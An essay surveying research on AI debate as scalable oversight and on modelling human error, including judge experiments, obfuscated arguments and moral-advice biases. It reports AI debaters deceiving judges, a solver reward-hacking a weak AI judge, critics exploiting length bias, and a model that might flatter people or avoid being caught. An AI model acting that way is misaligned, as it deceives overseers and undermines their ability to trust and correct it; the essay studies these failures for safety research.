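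Irving and colleagues stress that the PSPACE result is only an analogy. It assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who always gets the last small point right. With people as judges, debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

This claim replaces an explicit model of the judge's errors. The judge can be very bad at answering the original question, as long as they usually decide the smaller points in favour of the honest side. That is a weaker assumption than those behind inverse reinforcement learning, but it is still an assumption about human error, and it fails if the judge's errors favour the liar.

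Irving and colleagues tested debate between two programs using images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one chosen in advance. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

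Debate removed most of the judge's errors, but the liars won by finding the systematic ones that remained. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely, while successful lies in the debates were mostly about the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't show a dark gap that would have ruled out an 8.

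Irving and colleagues expected a similar problem with people from *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or finding out which questions people can't judge.

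### Arguments that hide their own flaw

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a different weakness in 2020, which they called the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a debater defending a wrong answer could build an argument so long and complicated that the opponent had no short and simple rebuttal.

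Prime numbers provide an example here too. Let x be the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but the rules require him to attack a particular one, and he can't tell which one is false. If he picks a true claim, he loses. Alice can make this argument without knowing where the flaw is.

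The original complexity result assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that a person could judge, which gives up much of the advantage of looking at only a small part of it.

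*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of his error.

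If only one of the ten ranges contains a factor, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities imply that her conclusion is false. Alice can't gain by challenging any of the probabilities, because she knows no more than Bob does about where the factor is. The paper proves that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth, and that he needs only somewhat more computing power than she does. This holds only if each step divides the claim into a small number of parts, because Bob's work grows exponentially with that number.

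The new rules make it harder for an honest prover to win. If Bob gives each of ten true steps a 95% chance and treats them as independent, he gives the whole chain only a 60% chance of being right. Alice can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, if two-thirds of all studies support a drug, the majority still does after a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

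These theorems concern what the debaters can compute, and they assume that the human judge's final ruling is correct. It takes experiments to find out how often the ruling is correct.

### How real judges did

The first experiments used questions about long stories. In 2022, very short debates did not make judges significantly more accurate, but a 2023 study using the same kind of questions found that debate helped. The 2023 researchers attributed the difference to longer debates and to their judges, who could question the debaters and couldn't read any of the story, whereas the earlier judges had seen part of it.

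Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid a text from the judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive helped further. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on many kinds of task. When the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. A hidden text makes honesty easier to demonstrate because the honest debater has evidence the judge lacks. A model that merely reasons better than the judge may have nothing as convincing to show.

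Later studies tested people who already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single model lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of at most 100 words each. The adviser was the same model, assigned to argue for the wrong statement half the time.

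| What the judges had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| A debate | 41% | 58% |
| A debate, then a different question on the same topic | 51% | 58% |
| A debate, then a majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The gains from debate on the same question and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant, while the other two changes were not. But the judges who read a debate began at 41% accuracy, so they would have gained about nine points by guessing at random. The judges with a single adviser began near 50%, so guessing would not have helped them. Judgments that are right 58% of the time are also a poor basis for training a model.

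Voting worked better, as would be expected if judges' errors after a debate are scattered enough for a group to cancel them out. Letting a group of judges discuss the debate added nothing. Judges in the debate and discussion groups were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 or higher after a debate, though only 28% of judgments were that confident. Developers might therefore get better results by training only on the confident judgments.

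Human time is expensive, so developers would like AI models to act as judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. In the COVID-19 study, models told to imitate particular people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people.

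All of these studies except the 2024 self-play experiment mainly used debaters with no special training for debate. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions before a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy rose and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

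In preliminary runs, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing more and more, because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. The word limit deals with one known bias, much like a length correction in a reward model, but it stops the critic from explaining subtle flaws fully.

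### Judges who defer to the machine

The single adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiment argued for the wrong statement half the time, so believing it was no better than tossing a coin. An ordinary assistant gives its best answer, which is usually right. A good supervision method should do better than accepting that answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found this surprisingly hard to achieve.

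In a 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. A later re-examination of the data cast doubt on whether this showed that people can question a model and catch its mistakes. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who ended up with the wrong one (5.6), and people did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

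Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. Harder questions probably also take more messages, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation. The pattern was absent from questions about long stories, where participants had no time to read the text and so had little knowledge of their own.

This strategy can produce a large gain even if no one catches a mistake through argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they get the 30 right and 70% of the other 70, for a total of 79. If a later model also gets those 30 right, it scores 79 alone and the person adds nothing. The gain came from questions that the person could answer and the model got wrong, and there will be fewer of these as models improve.

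In the first new experiment, 192 people answered questions with two possible answers and could talk to a chatbot. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn each. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who hadn't read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who had read them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. A longer version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), adds that the arguments for both answers did help on questions the model got wrong, though they gave no overall advantage.

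The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

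The people with guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted all its answers without doing any research would have done about as well. Experts reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

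Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, though less so than when they were right. This is an example of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. But people who are unfamiliar with a subject may find no contradiction only because they do not know where to look.

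Neither experiment tested a multi-turn debate, where an opponent would have a reason to supply the contradicting evidence that participants missed. Recchia and colleagues say their results imply little about stronger methods. But judges in a real debate may know or guess which answer the system under review prefers, and would then start with the same bias. The researchers also knew of no published test in which such a method, with human judges, had done better than showing people a leading model's own answer.

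### Persuasive debaters

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI was better than champion debaters at changing people's minds, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so when advisers had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, stronger ones made the judges less accurate. This is a strong reason not to rely on one adviser. The finding is less worrying for debate, because both debaters are equally persuasive. If their skill cancels out, the result depends on whether the true answer or the false one is easier to defend before that judge. Khan and colleagues' debates suggest that the true answer can be easier to defend, at least when the debaters have a text to quote from.

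The two debaters' skill may not cancel out if only one of them uses manipulative rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about four detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used one of four devices: an early impression meant to anchor the reader, faulty logic, jargon or extra length. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the devices moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any one device.

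If honest debaters won 60% of plain debates, a shift of that size in favour of the liar would reduce this to about 51%. But two features of the design probably made the devices look stronger than they would be in a real contest. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the padding or the bad logic, as a trained opponent would have good reason to do. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a device. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

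Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not be the only cause, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder.

Jargon and padding can sway a judge, but both debaters can use them, so the advantage may disappear. A bias towards a particular answer is more serious because only one debater can exploit it. For example, if a panel of city planners habitually underestimates costs, the debater who defends the low figure for a new railway has an advantage.

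### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written while he worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, tries to protect debate against systematic errors without having to find them first. He replaces the hope that judges are right about small points with a limit on how often they are wrong:

share of questions, drawn from μ, that the judge gets wrong ≤ ε

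Here μ describes how often each question comes up, and ε is a small number such as 1%. Nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong. The errors can be random or systematic, and can all point in the same direction. This assumption is an error model in the broad sense, but it consists of one number, ε, instead of a description of human psychology.

Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Irving lets Bob overrule the judge's answers on any set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives whatever Bob overrules. Such an argument would also survive the judge's real mistakes, because Bob could have chosen to overrule those answers.

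With 10,000 equally common questions and an ε of 1%, Bob may overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob can overrule it and win, even if she is right. If her case is that most of 1,000 answers support her, and 900 do, he can reduce that number only to 800, and she still wins. But if all 900 depend on one further answer, he can overrule that one instead. Alice therefore needs many independent answers to support her. Prover–estimator debate similarly requires stable arguments.

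Bob can't write out his decision for every possible question in advance, so Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. For each question put to the judge, Cliff says whether Bob may overrule the answer. The organizers can also ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't let Bob overrule too many. Cliff therefore needs a strategy for the whole debate before it starts. That could be very hard, and Irving was unsure how to relax the requirement.

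The greater difficulty is that a debate asks the judge to rule on very few questions, and the debaters determine which. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions, or 10,000 of them. If the debaters learn to steer every debate towards those 10,000, the judge will be wrong every time. The liars in the digit experiment did something similar when they won mostly with 8s and 9s. Irving points out that a low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough to make debate safe.

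Bob's power to overrule doesn't easily solve this. If he can overrule the judge on 1% of ordinary questions, that 1% may include every question a particular debate could reach, which would let him block true arguments as well as false ones. If the limit is instead 1% of the questions trained debaters ask the judge to decide, he can't correct a judge who is wrong on all of them. Developers can see those questions by watching the trained debaters, but they would still have to assume that people answer 99% of them correctly, and the questions may change as training continues.

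Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε by experiment without correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by using teams of people with more expertise and time. Developers who also knew μ could use these answers to estimate ε. That would reveal errors caused by haste or ignorance, but not errors that the experts share. The problem is worst for tasks that are hard to supervise.

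Irving's other suggestion was for developers to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on the task they cared about, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. He admitted this "isn't amazing". It would give developers as much protection as they could get while keeping the system useful, but the judge's real error rate could still be higher than the chosen ε.

Wei Dai also asked which questions have arguments that could survive Bob's interference. He imagined a judge who can say whether any computer program will ever stop running, and a debate about one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them. Alice would have a very hard time unless she could prove her case without the judge. Irving's reply dealt with how to set ε and did not address this example.

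Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single error rate was too crude and that the field needed a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated, or when they find a task especially difficult. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce predictable errors that all go in one direction. He wanted capable AI systems to research human error, but they would first have to be aligned enough to want to do it well.

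## Using a language model to tell mistakes from values

The 2018 argument was about what people want, and nobody has a set of correct answers to that question. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs a normative assumption to tell someone's mistakes from their values. People often put such assumptions in writing. They apologize, complain that they should have listened, warn their children against things they once did, and publish textbooks on cognitive bias. A language model trained on this writing can predict which acts people would call mistakes. Developers could use its predictions as the error model that Christiano found missing.

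A language model would be a far more detailed model of human error than the earlier ones. The Boltzmann formula describes every mistake with one number, and the limited-foresight models cover little beyond bad planning and slips. A language model can distinguish a promise made when drunk from one made after a week's thought, without a programmer having to anticipate the difference.

### What regret adds to behaviour

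Someone who takes 100 today over 120 in a month may have given in to temptation or may simply want the money now. Suppose they write a month later that they wish they had waited. An observer starts with even odds that the choice was a mistake, and believes that 60% of people who made a mistake would write this, compared with 10% of people who got what they wanted. The probability of a mistake then rises from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. A language model can supply rough estimates of these two percentages, 60% and 10%, because its training text includes many accounts by people who borrowed or spent too soon.

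Those two percentages depend on the normative assumption that people's considered statements are a better guide to what they want than their acts. An observer who trusted acts more might think that people express regret about spending because others expect it of them. That observer would use 10% for both groups and learn nothing from the complaint. Christiano's lookup table already contained people's statements, but a language model adds a vast number of examples of people disowning some of their acts and standing by others, and it can learn from these the assumption that most people make.

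People's statements about their choices can mislead a model. Suppose only 10% of those who take the early money regret it. If half of them post about it online, but only 2% of the others do, about three-quarters of the posts will express regret. A model that learned from the posts would greatly overestimate how often the choice is a mistake. People also regret sensible risks that turned out badly. Written advice also reflects its period, so a model trained only on Victorian advice books would probably class a married woman's wish for a career as a mistake.

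At best, a language model reproduces people's own theory of human error. It can apply that theory more thoroughly and to more cases than they do, but it may miss mistakes that nobody has written about.

### Predicting how people choose between gambles

A good error model should also predict how people behave. Gambles are a convenient test because anyone can calculate which one pays more on average, and psychologists have recorded thousands of cases in which people choose the one that pays less. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

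When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The researchers also asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were less rational and closer to people's real choices.

Liu and colleagues suggest that published text may make people look more rational than they are, because writers and editors remove mistakes from it. An observer who believes people are that rational will interpret their mistakes as preferences. Suppose someone takes 45 for certain over an even chance of 100, which is worth 50 on average. An observer who expects near-perfect rationality concludes that this person dislikes risk, and a machine acting for them may then keep turning down good risks.

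Like the models, people tend to interpret other people's choices as rational. In a second test, the models saw what someone had chosen from several sets of objects and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. So developers who check a model's inferences by asking people whether they sound right will probably miss this error.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

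The models in that study date from 2024 and had no special training in predicting people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) showed how much such training can help. The team built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments.

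For people whose data was not used in its training, Centaur assigned a geometric average probability of about 64% to the choices they made. The original Llama assigned about 56%, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments assigned about 57%. Centaur beat these specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's choices in some kinds of experiment it was not trained on, including one on moral decisions.

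Centaur reproduces some human errors too. In one experiment, players choose between two spaceships that usually fly to different planets, then look for treasure where they land. Suppose a ship makes a rare flight to the other planet and the player finds treasure there. Someone who plans ahead will switch ships next time, because the other ship usually goes to that planet. But many people choose the same ship again because it led to treasure. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the game, some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated choices that had led to treasure, and some did a mixture of both, much like the human players. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) agrees that Centaur matches the pattern of human errors in this game, but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead.

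Critics doubt that Centaur tells us much about the mind. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far more digits than people can and had superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would work on almost any data with regular patterns. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, a January 2026 study also questioned the original claims, suggesting that Centaur was mainly good at memorizing patterns. If so, its predictions may fail for decisions unlike those in psychology experiments.

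Even if Centaur predicted choices perfectly, it would be closer to Christiano's lookup table than to an error model. It could predict that someone will take 100 today without showing whether that choice is a mistake. The experimenters can identify mistakes in the spaceship game because they decided that the aim was to collect treasure, but nobody has settled the aim of a career or a marriage in this way.

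### Fitting preferences and errors together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates an agent's preferences and errors together. The agents were language models that researchers had told to have particular preferences. The joint estimate predicted new choices better than assuming that the agents acted on their assigned preferences, either perfectly or with only some imprecision. But by the impossibility theorem, better prediction can't show that the method separated preferences from errors correctly, and people may be harder to model than language models.

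Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models from several families questions that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Advanced large models often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs, such as judging a probability. But answers to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to losses, became more like people's as the models became larger or more advanced. Telling a model to decide rationally reduced its biases, so the models had evidently learned something about which answers count as mistakes.

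*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), the full report of that study, includes a question about how people distort probabilities. GPT-4 answered it rationally 92% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave either the rational answer or the typically human one. An error model built from a system that gives neither answer could contain mistakes that nobody would think to look for.

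### Omission bias in moral advice

Most moral questions lack the standard of correctness that gambles have, but researchers can still check whether a model's moral answers are consistent with each other. Suppose you hit a deer with your car and it is lying in the road, badly injured. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if you say to. A model answers no when asked whether you should tell the friend to go ahead. Now suppose the friend will kill the deer unless you object. The model again answers no when asked whether you should stop the friend. It has favoured doing nothing both times, even though the deer goes on suffering in the first case and dies quickly in the second. Psychologists call this preference for inaction *omission bias*.

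People share this bias toward inaction, but Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found it to be stronger in language models. They compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models usually endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas, but they were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

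A second study with 490 people confirmed the omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice even though the physical act stayed the same. People did not show this tendency.

Low-temperature sampling exaggerates majority views, which might explain the stronger omission bias. The preference for "no" must have another cause, because people don't share it.

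Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions like the one about the deer. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
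| Gemma 3 | 55% (12 billion parameters) | 30% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% (8 billion) | 11% (70 billion) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27% (9 billion) | 17% (27 billion) |

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which simulated supporters of different moral theories disagreed. Those dilemmas produced an average rate of about 30%, compared with 17% for a random sample of all their dilemmas. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent in the opposite way. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended action in both versions of 23% of the pairs.

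### Does reasoning reduce the bias?

Lee and colleagues found that omission bias fell on average when a model reasoned before answering, or when it stated a moral principle and then applied it. The bias rose when the model gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again. It also rose when the model was asked to imagine the reversed situation before answering.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model under uncertainty leans towards inaction, and that reasoning after an initial answer tends to justify that answer. This resembles what happened on the mathematics problems where a second look made GPT-4 less accurate. When the model reasoned first, some of the answers that had favoured inaction twice now favoured action twice. The share of consistent answers still rose on average, but by less than the fall in omission bias suggests.

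Whether choosing inaction twice is a mistake is a normative question. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die, or that they shouldn't interfere with a friend's decision, could answer "no" both times on principle. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't show whether action or inaction is morally better. Calling the pattern a bias assumes that only the outcome matters. The tendency to answer "no" is easier to call a mistake, since it is hard to think of a moral theory on which the right act depends on how someone words the question.

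### What comparisons with ethicists measure

People often think highly of the moral advice that language models give. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. Another study, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, also relied on people's perceptions. Such studies measure how good an answer seems to readers, because measuring whether it is right would require correct answers to compare it with.

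These ratings could come from better writing rather than better judgment. Maier, one of the researchers who measured omission bias, told PsyPost that people should not rely uncritically on language models' advice, even though it can seem compelling (*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). *A moral Turing test* (2026) found that people's agreement with a moral judgment also depends on whether they believe a person or a machine made it.

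The same work found that two older models reproduced a well-known framing effect. People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they can do it at a distance than when they have to push someone to their death. A reader who feels the same way will not mark a model down for showing this effect, whether or not the difference matters morally.

A model's measured agreement with people can depend on how the answer options are labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could change when the researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". Researchers who ask each question in only one format may be measuring a model's preference for a label.

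A system could instead learn from an expert, but imitation would again limit it to the expert's judgment. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that explained all the verdicts. At best, it could predict what that ethicist would say about a new case. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed a single right response for every example.

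### The dispute over GPT-4 and human values

In 2023 some people took GPT-4's grasp of ethics as evidence that a large part of the problem was already solved. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) addressed this claim to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long warned that advanced AI would be difficult to make safe. In one of Yudkowsky's best-known illustrations of MIRI's view, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a building, and a genie throws her out. The genie has granted the wish as stated, but the wish left out nearly everything the person cared about.

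GPT-4 would infer that the person wants their mother safe. Barnett argued that it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones "with fidelity approaching an average human", and could express its judgments in words anyone can read. He expected developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function for another system to maximize. Nate Soares of MIRI had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett thought GPT-4 was already fairly good at this, and that MIRI should therefore consider this part of the problem easier than it had.

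MIRI's researchers replied that they had never doubted that an AI could understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. A system may accurately predict what people would approve of and use this to flatter them or avoid being caught. Barnett claimed that MIRI had treated specifying the right values as a second hard problem, separate from making a system pursue them, and that language models had made real progress on it. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

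Barnett seems right that there were two problems, and that the genie's mistake no longer looks hard to avoid. But he would accept as adequate a model about as good as people at telling good outcomes from bad, and he thought it unreasonable to demand more. A model that meets this standard still makes human errors and lacks whatever would correct them. If another system then searches hard for outcomes that the model rates highly, it may find the ones that people would wrongly approve, as happens with reward models.

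Soares made a related objection in the comments. He didn't think ordinary people could directly name a goal that would be safe for a superintelligent system to maximize, so a model that matched them couldn't either. Careful people might do so indirectly, by telling the system to pursue whatever they would want after much more thought. Soares suggested testing whether a model trained only on text up to 1990 would come up with this idea when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next models to pass.

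A model that passed would still have to imitate a person's reflection accurately. Soares expected that subtle flaws in its picture of how people do philosophy would compound into large differences in the conclusions. That depends on whether reflection corrects earlier errors or builds on them. Suppose each step of reasoning adds one unit of error. If each step also halves the error already there, the total never reaches two units. If each step instead increases the existing error by 10%, the total after 50 steps is more than 1,100 units. Nobody has measured which case is closer to moral reflection, in people or in models.

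Soares didn't consider this the main danger. He thought making an AI pursue any chosen goal was much harder than choosing the goal.

### Is there a best account of human mistakes?

In a 2018 comment on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Wei Dai proposed a two-stage way to learn a person's values that relied on the person's own reflection. The AI would first learn how the person wanted to live while they were still working out what they valued. They might want, for example, a safe place to think, people to talk to and protection from pressure. The AI would then work out what they would come to value if they lived that way. As an alternative, Wei Dai imagined a system so good at philosophy that a person could just ask it, "What is my utility function?"

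Shah answered that the two-stage proposal also contains an error model. It assumes that anything people do may be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most and could work, but might be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, yet they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

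Wei Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He wanted protection from an AI's arguments only because he didn't know how to expose himself to them safely. Shah accepted that the proposal would therefore not find a person's true utility function, but thought it might come close enough to produce a great future, perhaps only slightly worse than the best possible. How much worse depends on how hard a system pursues the flawed utility function. An error at the start could also affect everything a person concludes later.

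The commenter who had called "true" a normative word thought that talking about a true utility function implied that there was a best mistake model, independent of anyone's judgment, and that people could become more and more confident they had found it. The commenter expected people to always worry instead that they were making some mistake by a standard they couldn't properly describe. Shah replied that he did assume there was a best mistake model, but that it need not be independent of human judgment.

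If the best model depends on human judgment, it may also depend on the order in which people consider arguments. Shah pointed out that someone who hears a convincing moral argument A but never B may end up with different life goals from someone who hears B but never A. A commenter, Lukas, hoped this would rarely change what he considered most important, as long as nobody was pressuring him for their own purposes. If he is right, different routes mostly lead to similar conclusions, and an AI can aim for those. If not, an AI that chooses which argument to present first also influences the person's eventual values.

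A language model could make such choices without anyone intending it. A person might ask it whether they were wrong to leave a job, and its answer would suggest judging the decision by a particular standard, such as loyalty or ambition. If the person adopts that standard, the model's answer will look correct afterwards.

### Why philosophy is slow to correct its mistakes

Philosophers can rarely test their ideas against the world the way scientists often can, and Wei Dai has argued that this makes it dangerous to rely on philosophical answers in building AI. He raised the point in 2025 in a discussion with Irving, whose version of debate allows for a limited share of errors by the judge. If some of the judge's errors are philosophical, someone has to fix the philosophy, and Wei Dai saw no quick way to become confident that a proposed fix is right. His examples were formal theories of decision-making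 and of inference that had looked good at first but turned out to be flawed on further examination.

Irving was more hopeful. Newton's physics is wrong in general, yet engineers still use it where they know it works. People might similarly use an imperfect philosophical theory within its limits, and an AI system could tell them when a question fell outside those limits. If the system knew a better theory that nobody could check, people would have to do without its benefits. Irving thought this loss might be acceptable, unless rivals gained a decisive advantage by using the better theory.

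Wei Dai doubted that people could say where their philosophical theories hold. He also described philosophy as path-dependent, because people accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. The long-standing split between analytic and continental philosophers is an example. He hoped people could still make progress together if left to themselves, but thought the process was fragile and probably couldn't withstand much pressure from systems built to influence it.

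One participant in that discussion distinguished questions whose true answer is hard to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only deliberate about what they want. He put ethics in the second group. If he is right, an AI can't be more accurate than people about ethics, as it can about mathematics, but it could still be better or worse at helping them deliberate. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) likewise points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists, which philosophers dispute.

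### What "better than human" could mean for a moral judgment

The least controversial meaning is *more consistent*. Researchers can test this without knowing the right verdict, by rewording a case or reversing the order of the options and counting how often the verdict changes. A model whose verdict changes less often than people's do has improved on them in this respect. However, a model could be perfectly consistent by always favouring the richer party. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in the title of their comment, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

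A judgment can also be *better informed*. Many moral disagreements depend partly on facts, such as whether a longer prison sentence deters crime or how a patient will feel after an operation. Developers can train a model on questions like these and check the answers later, as they do with forecasts. This could correct mistakes that nearly everyone makes about what will happen, but it could not correct mistakes about how much those outcomes matter.

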